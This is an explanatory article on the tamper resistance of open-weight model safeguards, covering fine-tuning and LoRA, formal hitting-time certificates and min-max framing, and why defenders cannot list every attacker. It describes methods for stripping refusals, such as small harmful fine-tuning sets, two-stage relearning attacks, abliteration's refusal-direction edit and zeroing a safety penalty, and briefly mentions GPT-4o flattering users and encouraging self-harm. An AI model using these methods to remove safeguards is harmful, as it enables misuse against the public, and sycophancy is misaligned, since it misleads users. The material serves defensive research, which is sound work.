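# Why defenders cannot enumerate every attacker on a released AI model, and what they assume instead

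## Released models, their safeguards and the people who modify them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually build safeguards into the model before publishing it, for instance by training it to refuse requests for help with weapons or fraud. But anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and a fairly small amount of further training is often enough to remove the safeguards. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives such deliberate changes. Researchers have proposed many ways to increase it, but in every case the defender has to finish the work before knowing who will attack the model or how. Ideally a safeguard would hold against every attacker who could feasibly try. Nobody knows how to list those attackers or reason about all of them at once, so each proposal relies on some assumption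 about what the attacker will do.

### What a developer gives away

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, fits into a 60.8 GiB file and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Training it took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but anyone who downloads the file can use the trained model without paying for that training.

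The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options for sharing a model. A company can keep the model entirely to itself, offer it through a chat application, or let customers send it requests from their own software. It can also sell fine-tuning as a service, where customers supply data and the company does the training on its own machines. Publishing the weights goes further than any of these. Some developers also publish the training code and data, and the term "open source" really fits only those releases.

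There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so groups without that much money depend on released weights to do things like adapt a model to a minority language or study its flaws. They can also run the model on their own computers and keep sensitive data there.

A developer cannot take back weights it has released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other people's disks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight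 model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can neither add protections nor withdraw access once the weights are out.

The company running a closed model can also screen inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone running a downloaded model can leave out the filters, and nobody monitors how they use it. The safeguards that matter for an open-weight model are therefore properties of the weights themselves, such as a tendency to refuse or a lack of hazardous knowledge. OpenAI tried to build both into its gpt-oss models by filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and later training the models to refuse a wide range of requests.

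How much this matters depends on what the models can do, and the best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a general capability score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

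### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning means training a released model further on new data. A company building a legal assistant and a criminal removing a model's refusals can use the same procedure with different examples.

The first ingredient is a dataset of prompts $x_i$, each with a response $y_i$ that the trainer would like the model to give. An attacker might collect harmful requests and pair each one with an answer that complies. The second is a loss, a number that measures how far the model currently is from giving those responses. The usual choice is

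$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $N$ is the number of examples, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the response $y_i$ after the prompt $x_i$. If that probability is 1, the example adds nothing to the loss. At 0.5 its logarithm contributes 0.69, and at 0.01 it contributes 4.6. A model that reliably refuses gives very little probability to a compliant answer, so the attacker's loss starts high.

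The training software then computes the gradient of the loss, written $\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. This is a list with one entry for each weight, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Moving every weight a little way in the opposite direction should lower the loss:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. If the learning rate is too low, the model hardly changes. If it is too high, the weights overshoot and the model may lose its general abilities along with its refusals.

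The optimiser is the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The formula above is plain gradient descent, the simplest optimiser. Adam, which is commonly used for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. With 100 examples in batches of ten, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes ten steps, and five epochs take fifty. The number of steps is a rough measure of how much computation an attack requires, and much of the theory of tamper resistance is about increasing that number.

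An attack can lower a model's loss on harmful examples and still fail, because the model may lose general ability in the process. A fraudster, for example, has little use for a model that no longer refuses but cannot write a coherent paragraph. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful loss, the model's average prediction error on responses that fulfil harmful requests, from capability loss, its error on tasks that measure general ability. The attacker wants both to be low.

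Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and there is a cheaper way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

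where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the first step begins from exactly the model that the developer released.

A square matrix with 12,288 rows, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. Hu and colleagues found that rank 2 could be sufficient, and at that rank $A$ and $B$ together hold 49,152 numbers, about one three-thousandth as many. On the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB and did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better on the tasks they tried. The user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ after training, so the modified model runs as fast as the original. Attackers benefit from these savings as much as anyone else, although LoRA was not designed for them.

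### Removing refusals

In late 2023 several groups showed how little fine-tuning it takes to undo safety training. In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They trained each model on between 10 and 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then gave it 330 other harmful instructions in 11 categories of prohibited use and had GPT-4 grade the responses. Both models had largely stopped refusing. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20.

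In the same paper, training on ten examples with no overtly harmful content, written to make the model put obedience first, also got both models to fulfil almost any harmful instruction. Ordinary instruction-following datasets, of the kind a well-meaning customer might use, weakened refusals too, though by less. So a safeguard can weaken without anyone attacking it, and a defender cannot recognise every dangerous dataset by looking for harmful content.

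*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) reviews experiments in which LoRA fine-tuning cut refusal rates to nearly zero on a series of Llama 2 models for less than $200. Those models had no special protection against retraining. Researchers have since developed methods meant to provide it, but in November 2025 the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described these protections as reversible with fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples.

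People outside laboratories also remove safeguards from released models. Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face in February 2024 and got 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many of the people behind these models seem to want uninhibited fiction or role-play, and the researchers found no model built explicitly for fraud or other crime. The lack of such models is weak evidence about criminals, who have little reason to publish their work under a searchable name. By 2026, according to Casper and colleagues, people had fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning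 sufficiently burdensome.

### Who moves first

The defender acts once, before release. The attacker then gets the finished weights, can examine them for as long as they like, and chooses everything that happens next. Zloczower and colleagues list the attacker's choices as the training data, the objective (the loss to minimise), the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. Rosati and colleagues add the model's architecture and the way it generates text, which anyone who holds the weights can also change. An attack protocol is a full description of one set of these choices, including which parameters to train and any changes made to the model beforehand.

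A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in a much stronger position than one that releases its model's weights. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI let them control only one training setting, the number of epochs. The company could also have inspected their data, refused the job or tested the resulting model before letting them use it. A developer can't do any of this after an open-weight release.

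The attacker sets a training budget after the defender has stopped work on the safeguard, so an attacker can run 10,000 steps against a defence tested against 1,000. Rehearsing longer attacks while building the safeguard may well make an attack harder, but the attacker can still train for longer than the defender rehearsed. The attacker also makes every other choice on the list after the defender has stopped.

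Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who has enough harmful data to train on but too little computing power to build a comparable model from scratch. This limit is sensible because someone with the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b could train their own model instead of tampering with gpt-oss-120b, and no safeguard inside the released model could stop them.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

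Rosati and colleagues call a model "immunized" against this kind of attacker if it meets three conditions, and they add an optional fourth.

The central requirement is resistance, which means that harmful fine-tuning should fail to push the model past a maximum acceptable score on a measure of harmfulness. The defender chooses both the measure and the maximum. Resistance is strong if the fine-tuning fails however long the attacker trains, and weak if it eventually succeeds but takes more steps than the attacker can afford. For example, a fraudster who fine-tunes an ordinary model on scam emails might get usable scams after 50 steps. A weakly resistant model might need 500,000 steps, by which point the computing would cost more than the scam could earn. Most of the difficulty in making this definition exact is in specifying which attackers the model must resist.

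A developer could get a great deal of resistance by publishing random numbers in place of a model, which is why the second condition is stability. If $g$ measures performance on a set of harmless reference tasks $D_{\text{ref}}$, then the original model $M$ and the immunized model $M^*$ should score about the same at release:

$$g(M, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M^*, D_{\text{ref}}).$$

A model that scored 70% on a general knowledge test before immunization should still score about 70% afterwards. Rosati and colleagues add that immunization should not make the model easier to manipulate through prompts.

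The third condition, generalization, is needed because the defender will almost never have the attacker's dataset. Resistance that a defender builds with one set of harmful examples has to hold against others. In the easier, in-domain version, the defender and attacker use different datasets of the same kind, such as two collections of toxic comments. In the cross-domain version, the kinds differ, as when the defender prepares with toxic comments and the attacker uses harmful questions and answers. Rosati and colleagues consider it an open question how much cross-domain protection defenders can realistically expect.

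Trainability, the optional condition, is met when harmless fine-tuning still works and takes roughly as many steps as it would on the undefended model. A hospital, for example, should be able to teach the model to turn structured patient records into readable summaries about as quickly as before. A model without this property could still be safe. But much of the value of open weights comes from adapting them, and Rosati and colleagues expect that people with innocent projects would otherwise have a motive to break the defence. Trainability is in tension with resistance because the hospital and the fraudster run the same algorithm, so a defence that stops the fraudster by slowing down all learning also slows down the hospital.

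These conditions specify the attacker's data more precisely than the rest of the attack. To test resistance, Rosati and colleagues recommend trying a wide range of learning rates and as many harmful examples or epochs as possible. They say an attacker could also vary the batch size and type of optimiser, but that these are harder to specify. Their framework excludes reinforcement learning and direct editing of the weights. They do, however, ask defenders to attack their own defences using knowledge of how they work. For example, if a defence relies on the attacker following gradients, its designers should try Newton's method, which also uses information about how the gradient changes.

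## Robustness to every feasible attacker, stated exactly

The resistance condition doesn't specify which attackers a model has to resist. A defender can choose a set of attacks and, before releasing the model, try to prove a minimum number of training steps that even the fastest of them needs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions for this approach.

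### Attack protocols and hitting times

An attack protocol $A$ must be detailed enough that two people following it would run the same attack, down to how they draw batches.

The hitting time of a protocol is the number of training steps it needs to bring the loss on the attacker's data down to a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

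Here $\theta$ is the released model and $\theta_t$ is the same model after $t$ steps of the attack. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the randomness in the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never reaches $\epsilon$, the hitting time is infinite. The loss starts above $\epsilon$, so a successful attack takes at least one step.

This is easy to check by hand for a model with a single weight. Suppose its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$ and the developer releases it at $\theta = 0$, where the loss is 0.5. The attacker wants to reduce the loss to 0.005 or less. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the loss by $(1-\eta)^2$. The attack takes 22 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, four at $\eta = 0.5$, and one at $\eta = 1$. At $\eta = 2$, the weight alternates between 0 and 2 and the loss stays at 0.5, so the hitting time is infinite.

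Nobody can run an attack on a real model forever to find out whether its hitting time is infinite. A run that has not succeeded when the experimenter stops it shows only that the hitting time is longer than the run. Rosati and colleagues record a run that fails within 500 steps as "> 500". In one of their experiments, some runs with this entry had reached 66% accuracy after 500 steps, just short of the 70% target. In others, the gradient was exactly zero, so the weights would never have moved.

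### The fastest attack in a family

A certificate is a proved lower bound on hitting time. To state one, the developer needs a family of attack protocols, written $\mathfrak{A}$, and some quantity $\gamma(\theta)$ that they can measure on the released model. The certificate is then a bound $B$ that satisfies

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \;\le\; \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

for every model and every attack dataset in a class that the developer specifies in advance.

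The symbol "inf" is short for infimum, the largest number that is no greater than any of the hitting times. Since hitting times are whole numbers or infinite, the infimum is the hitting time of the fastest attack in the family. If the family for the one-weight model contains the learning rates 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the infimum is four steps. A claimed bound of ten steps would be false, even though two of the three attacks take more than ten.

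Rosati and colleagues call a certificate attack-relative if its family contains a single protocol. A developer who proves that the one-weight model withstands 21 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 has a correct attack-relative certificate, but an attacker who uses a learning rate of 1 still succeeds immediately. A robust certificate must hold for every attack in a larger family. "Robust" only means robust to that family, which could be as small as five learning rates or include several optimisers and ways of altering the model beforehand.

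The attacker's loss starts above the threshold, so every attack needs at least one step, and a certificate is informative only if its lower bound exceeds one. To be useful, the bound must exceed the number of steps attackers can run. The 2024 immunization paper called this weak resistance. Strong resistance would mean that no attack in the family ever reaches the threshold.

Experiments can only bound the infimum from above. If somebody breaks a safeguard in 66 steps, the fastest attack in any family containing theirs takes at most 66 steps. If their attack fails, that proves nothing about the attacks they did not run. Testing can therefore refute a robust certificate, but it cannot establish one unless the family is small enough to run in full. Proving one is also hard. The October 2026 paper's main result is that the amount of harmful information in a released model does not by itself guarantee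 slow recovery.

### The same requirement as a min-max problem

Another way to write the requirement is to fix the attacker's budget at $T$ steps and look at the result. Let $A(\theta)$ be the model that the attacker ends up with, and let $S$ measure how well it serves their purpose. The defender's problem is

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta_0}\; \max_{A \in \mathfrak{A}_T}\; S(A(\theta)),$$

where $\mathfrak{A}_T$ contains the attacks in the family that stop within $T$ steps, and $\Theta_0$ contains the models that are useful enough to release. The maximum is on the inside because the attacker moves second. For any weights the defender might publish, the attacker picks the attack that works best on those weights. The defender therefore judges each candidate model by its worst case and publishes the one whose worst case is least bad.

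The choice of $S$ matters a great deal, because an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable. With the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ and capability loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ from the previous section, the simplest choice is

$$S(\theta') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{L}_h(\theta') \le \epsilon \text{ and } \mathcal{L}_c(\theta') \le \kappa,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is the worst capability loss that the attacker would put up with. If the hitting time also requires both conditions, the two ways of writing the requirement agree. The inner maximum is 0 exactly when the fastest attack in the family needs more than $T$ steps.

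A defence can therefore succeed either by keeping the model from becoming harmful or by ensuring that an attack that makes it harmful also makes it useless. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, count an attack that breaks the model as a win for the defender. They consider a model broken when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubles, which is an increase of about 0.69 in the average loss per token. They also found that a harmfulness score can be misleading on its own, because the automatic classifier they used sometimes flagged repetitive or garbled text as harmful.

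Where to set $\kappa$ is a matter of judgement. Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned defended models on harmful data and tracked harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy on general multiple-choice questions. In one run, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while accuracy fell from 57% to 50%, a loss most attackers would probably accept. In another, harmfulness ended at 0.24, but few attackers would want the model because its accuracy fell from 46% to 26%, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options.

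No defence has solved the min-max problem for a large language model, and the training methods in use replace the inner maximum with something easier to compute. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks and minimises its average loss over them. Other methods do use a maximum, but only over small, bounded changes to the model, and an attacker's training run can exceed that bound.

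An average score across attacks can look good even when one attack succeeds, whereas the min-max problem would count only the worst attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on the biosecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Guessing gives 25%, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. With one version of TAR, the average score after 26 attacks was 44.9%, but attacks that trained the model first on harmless data and then on biosecurity data raised the score to 58.7%. When the researchers added this kind of two-stage attack to the ones TAR simulates, the score after such attacks fell to 29.7%.

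### What "feasible" adds

The problem has no useful solution unless the family of attackers is limited. If the family includes an attacker who trains a harmful model from scratch, then $A(\theta)$ is the same harmful model whatever $\theta$ is, and the inner maximum is 1 for every model the defender could publish.

Threat models therefore exclude such attackers. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into training the original model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone who has the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil the released one, which means training a new model to imitate its outputs. The distilled copy has its own weights, so a safeguard that makes the original weights hard to retrain does not affect it.

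The feasible attacker set contains every protocol that some attacker could carry out within a stated limit on resources and knowledge. It includes attacks far larger than those researchers usually test. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. Even if each step took a full minute on eight processors, the whole attack would use only about 67 processor-hours. One per cent of the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would be enough for more than 150,000 such steps. An attacker with that budget would still have far too little compute to train a comparable model, so excluding people who can train from scratch does not justify stopping at 500 steps.

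Later papers test longer or more varied attacks, but each still stops somewhere:

- Tamirisa and colleagues used 500 steps by default and varied the optimiser, learning rate, data, batch size and choice of trainable weights. They found that TAR's resistance to a biosecurity attack was consistent for 500 steps. Over 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the training examples.
- In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues allowed 510 steps for relearning biosecurity knowledge, but tried a range of learning rates and several optimisers.
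- Zloczower and colleagues trained for 3,375 steps at three learning rates, with one dataset and one loss. They point out that this is also a finite budget, and that they cannot tell whether a defence that survived it would survive a longer attack.

An attack's result can depend on the order of the examples, which is awkward for a definition based on averages because an attacker can shuffle the data several times, run the attack on each ordering and keep the best result. To cover this, the defender would have to treat every ordering as a separate protocol in the family.

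The number of training steps is also an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Training for 500 steps uses 4,000 examples at eight per step but 32,000 at 64 per step, which takes much more computation. An attacker might also spend time altering the model before training begins. Rosati and colleagues count only the training steps after any such preparation, and note that a certificate about computation would have to account for the preparation separately.

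The limit on knowledge depends on what the developer is worried about. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* distinguishes a safety setting, where the aim is to prevent accidents and nobody is trying to break the safeguard, from a security setting with motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. A motivated attacker can do everything an ordinary user can, and more, so the same model could have a large bound in the safety setting and a very small one in the security setting.

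### How the bound falls as the family grows

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, for example, Rosati and colleagues took a model that TAR's developers had trained to resist relearning and fine-tuned all its weights on 1,020 of the WMDP biosecurity questions. They tested it on 255 others, on which it initially scored 29%. They did three runs at each of five learning rates. Each run lasted at most 510 steps (three passes through the data in batches of six) and ended early if the model got more than 60% of the test questions right or if its perplexity doubled.

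The table below adds the learning rates to the family one at a time.

| Learning rate added | Average steps to pass 60% | Final accuracy | Fastest in the family so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | not reached in 510 | 30.7% | more than 510 |
| 0.000005 | 126 | 60.9% | 126 |
| 0.000008 | 76 | 62.0% | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 66 | 63.8% | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 66 | 61.8% | 66 |

The paper lists "510" for the lowest learning rate because the runs stopped there. The model had barely learned anything by then, so its true hitting time at that rate is more than 510 steps and could be far more. Someone who tested only this rate might conclude that TAR withstands 500 steps of training. Every row uses the same model and differs only in which attacks are permitted, and adding the second learning rate to the family lowers the figure to 126.

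The last column can never go up. If every attack in a family $\mathfrak{A}$ also belongs to a larger family $\mathfrak{A}'$, then

$$\inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}'} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) \;\le\; \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A),$$

because the fastest attack in the smaller family is still available in the larger one. A new attack either beats it or changes nothing. The fifth learning rate changes nothing on average, although its three runs varied widely and at least one of them finished in fewer than 66 steps. Learning rates outside the range in the table would not have helped the attacker here. Lower ones were too slow to succeed in 510 steps, and higher ones broke the model.

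Six of the other defences in the same comparison, like TAR, held out for all 510 steps at the lowest learning rate. All six failed at higher ones.

These results look very different from those of Tamirisa and colleagues, who showed an attack on TAR making little progress in 1,000 steps. That attack's learning rate was 0.00002, which lies between the two fastest rates in the table, so the learning rate alone cannot explain the difference. The data may explain part of it, since the faster attacks trained directly on questions from the benchmark. Both results can be correct, because each is about a particular set of attacks. But a robust certificate for a family containing both sets could not exceed about 66 steps, because it would have to hold against the faster attacks.

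TAR still slowed the attacker. An undefended Llama model in the same comparison passed 60% after ten steps at its fastest learning rate, although it had started higher, at 48%.

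## Why the set of attackers cannot be listed

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as a model that no attacker can make both harmful and useful "using any feasible adaptation strategy". To check this directly, a developer would have to list every feasible strategy and try each one. Five obstacles prevent this. Two have short proofs, and the other three are facts about cost, timing and what researchers currently know. Together, the five don't show that a guarantee is impossible, because mathematicians often prove things about sets that are too large to list.

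### Harmful weights that already exist

Suppose the requirement really did cover every attack. Let $\theta$ be the released weights, and suppose that some other setting of the same weights, $\theta_h$, makes the model both harmful and capable. One possible attack uses the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_h\rVert^2$, which is half the squared distance between the current weights and the harmful ones. Its gradient is $\theta-\theta_h$, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives

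$$\theta_1 = \theta - (\theta - \theta_h) = \theta_h.$$

The attack succeeds in one step whatever the developer released, so no certificate that covers it can guarantee that an attacker needs more than one step. This proof assumes only that $\theta_h$ exists. For refusals, it almost certainly does, because a developer adding a tamper-resistant safeguard usually starts from an ordinary model of the same shape, and harmful fine-tuning of that model would produce a suitable $\theta_h$. Its existence is less certain for a capability that no model of that size has ever had.

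A limit on computing power does not exclude this attack, because a single step takes almost no computation. The attack may seem unfair, since anyone who had a copy of $\theta_h$ would not need the released model. But to exclude it, the developer also has to limit what the attacker knows, which is hard to define.

Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, say 160 bits, and its users rely on nobody being able to find a collision, which is two different inputs with the same output. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that a short, fast program for printing a collision always exists. There are $2^{161}-1$ strings of at most 160 bits but only $2^{160}$ possible outputs, so at least two of the strings must collide, and the program only has to contain those two strings and print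 them. The claim that no efficient program outputs a collision is therefore false for every hash function. People mean that nobody knows such a program, but Rogaway notes that it is hard to build a mathematical theory on what people happen to know.

Rogaway's reasoning about hash functions also applies to AI models. "No feasible attack succeeds" has to mean something like "nobody knows an attack that succeeds and that they have the resources to run". One difference is size, since two 160-bit strings fit on a line of text, while a full set of weights for gpt-oss-120b takes up 60.8 GiB. But a stored attack could be much smaller than the full weights. LoRA fine-tuning is often enough to remove refusals, so an attacker may need only the small correction $BA$, which somebody else could have trained and put online.

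### Too many attacks to test

An attack protocol has at least eight components: the data, loss, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, choice of trainable weights, changes made before training, and number of steps. Ten options for each would give 100 million protocols. If each run took one hour on one processor, running them one after another would take about 11,400 years. A company with 10,000 processors could finish in about 14 months, but it would use nearly 50 times the processor-hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, and it would have to start again each time it revised the safeguard.

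Testing the model at intervals during a long run also gives results for shorter runs, which could cut the total to 10 million. But ten options is far too few for the data, since there are more than $10^{241}$ ways to choose 100 training examples from a pool of 10,000, even ignoring their order. Li and colleagues likewise say that the defender cannot enumerate all the data that would teach a harmful capability, and so collects a limited sample, the proxy dataset. The set of feasible attacks is finite, because computers store numbers with limited precision and attackers have limited time, but it is too large for anyone to test in full.

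Testing a random sample gives only limited assurance. If 1,000 protocols drawn at random from the 100 million all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the full set would succeed. Up to about 300,000 protocols could therefore still succeed, and attackers do not choose protocols at random.

Any list would also omit methods that nobody has thought of yet. One such method, now called abliteration, relies on a 2024 finding about how models refuse. *INSEP* (2026), a paper about defending against it, describes the procedure. The attacker runs the model on some harmful prompts and some harmless ones, averages the internal activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $\hat r$ that largely controls whether the model refuses. The attacker then edits every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's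 main internal state:

$$W \;\mapsto\; (I - \hat r\hat r^{\top})\,W.$$

This removes the component of the matrix's output along $\hat r$. The attack takes no training steps. Meta could not have listed this attack when it released Llama-2 in 2023.

### The developer has to choose first

The order in which the two sides choose would matter even if there were only a few attacks. Suppose there are two safeguards and two attacks, and each safeguard stops a different attack but fails against the other. A company that sees the attack before choosing a safeguard can always stop it, but a developer that has to publish first will always lose, because the attacker can pick the attack that the published safeguard doesn't stop. An open-weight developer therefore needs one safeguard that stops every attack, which is a much stronger requirement than having some safeguard for each attack.

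Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, show how much a company can gain by keeping control of the training. Their method is meant for fine-tuning services. Before training starts, the company records the model's final internal state when it refuses a few dangerous requests. It then adds a penalty to the customer's loss for moving those states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}.$$

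Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, an automatic classifier rated 70.7% of the model's responses to harmful requests as harmful, averaged over the four tasks. With the penalty, the average was 5.7%. The company needs only control of the training loss, not a list of attacks or a copy of the attacker's data.

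The company loses that control when it releases the weights, because the penalty is part of the training software. Anyone training a downloaded copy can set $\lambda$ to zero. In the paper's test of different values on one task, 5.8% of responses were harmful with $\lambda = 50$ and 67.8% with $\lambda = 0$.

### No single attack is known to be the fastest

The length of the list would not matter if one attack on it were always at least as fast as the others. The developer could run that attack alone, and its hitting time would be the infimum for the whole family. A weaker result would also be useful, such as a proof that a particular attack never takes more than ten times as long as the fastest one. If that attack took 5,000 steps on some model, no attack in the family could break the model in fewer than 500.

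Nobody has proved anything like this for attacks that people can run on large models, and experiments suggest that the fastest attack depends on the defence. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues attacked a range of defended models at several learning rates. A model trained with NPO-SAM, a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge, scored above 60% on the biosecurity questions after an average of 43 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, and 63 steps at 0.00003. The higher rate was faster against a model from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of its training data. That model was still below 60% after 510 steps at the lower rate, but scored above it after 126 steps at the higher one.

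The ranking of optimisers can change as well. Rosati and colleagues used two newer optimisers, Sophia and Muon, to restore biosecurity knowledge to a Llama model that had been trained to lose it. Sophia took an average of 36 steps to pass 60% at its lowest learning rate, while Muon took 316 at its fastest. After the researchers applied a mild version of their own defence, SpecDef, which rescales some of the weights to make training unstable, Sophia broke the model at every learning rate they tried. Muon still passed 60%, in an average of 140 steps, although its three runs varied widely.

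Attackers can also tailor an attack to a specific model. Li and colleagues, for example, used an immunized image generator's own gradients to make small changes to the training images, so that training on them would move the model away from the region where the defence worked. The best changes differ for each model, so a developer can't prepare one set of altered images to test against.

### Blocking some directions leaves others

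Some defences try to identify the directions in which harmful training moves the weights and make movement in those directions useless to the attacker. Lu and colleagues argue, using a proposition and an experiment, that there are too many useful directions for this to work.

Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. The attacker draws a random vector $a$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ entries and never changes it. The only change they may make to $W$ is

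$$\Delta W = b\,a^{\top},$$

where $b$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ entries and starts at zero. This is LoRA with rank 1 and half of the correction frozen, so the attacker can train only $b$. If $G$ is the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to $W$, the gradient with respect to $b$ is $Ga$. The attacker is stuck only if $Ga = 0$, which means that $a$ lies in the null space of $G$. Unless $G$ is itself zero, the null space has at most $d_{\text{in}}-1$ dimensions. It is like a flat sheet in a room, and a point chosen at random in the room has zero probability of landing exactly on the sheet. With probability 1, then, some small change to $b$ lowers the harmful loss.

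Attackers who draw different random vectors also move the weights in almost unrelated directions. The cosine similarity of two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, works out as

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(b_1, b_2)\,\cos(a_1, a_2).$$

Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, the typical size of $\cos(a_1,a_2)$ is about 1/64, and multiplying by $\cos(b_1,b_2)$ can only make it smaller.

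Lu and colleagues tried eight random vectors on a language model. In every trial, the resulting model gave harmful responses to more than 65% of harmful requests. The cosine similarities between the eight updates were all below 0.01 in absolute value.

The proposition is fairly weak. It guarantees only that a small enough first step will help, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not imply eventual success, for which they rely on the eight trials. The first step may also help very little. For the same distance moved, the best update of this restricted kind typically lowers the loss about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$ as much as following the full gradient would. That fraction is again 1/64 for a matrix with 4,096 columns.

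The extension of the result to defences that block certain directions also has a gap. It relies on the fact that a random vector will almost surely have some component outside the blocked directions, but the gradient needs one as well. Consider a model with two weights and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-1)^2$. If a defence blocks changes to $w_1$, the attacker can still change $w_2$, but this has no effect on the loss. The argument therefore does not cover a defence that blocks every useful direction, and experiments are needed to determine whether real defences leave any useful directions open.

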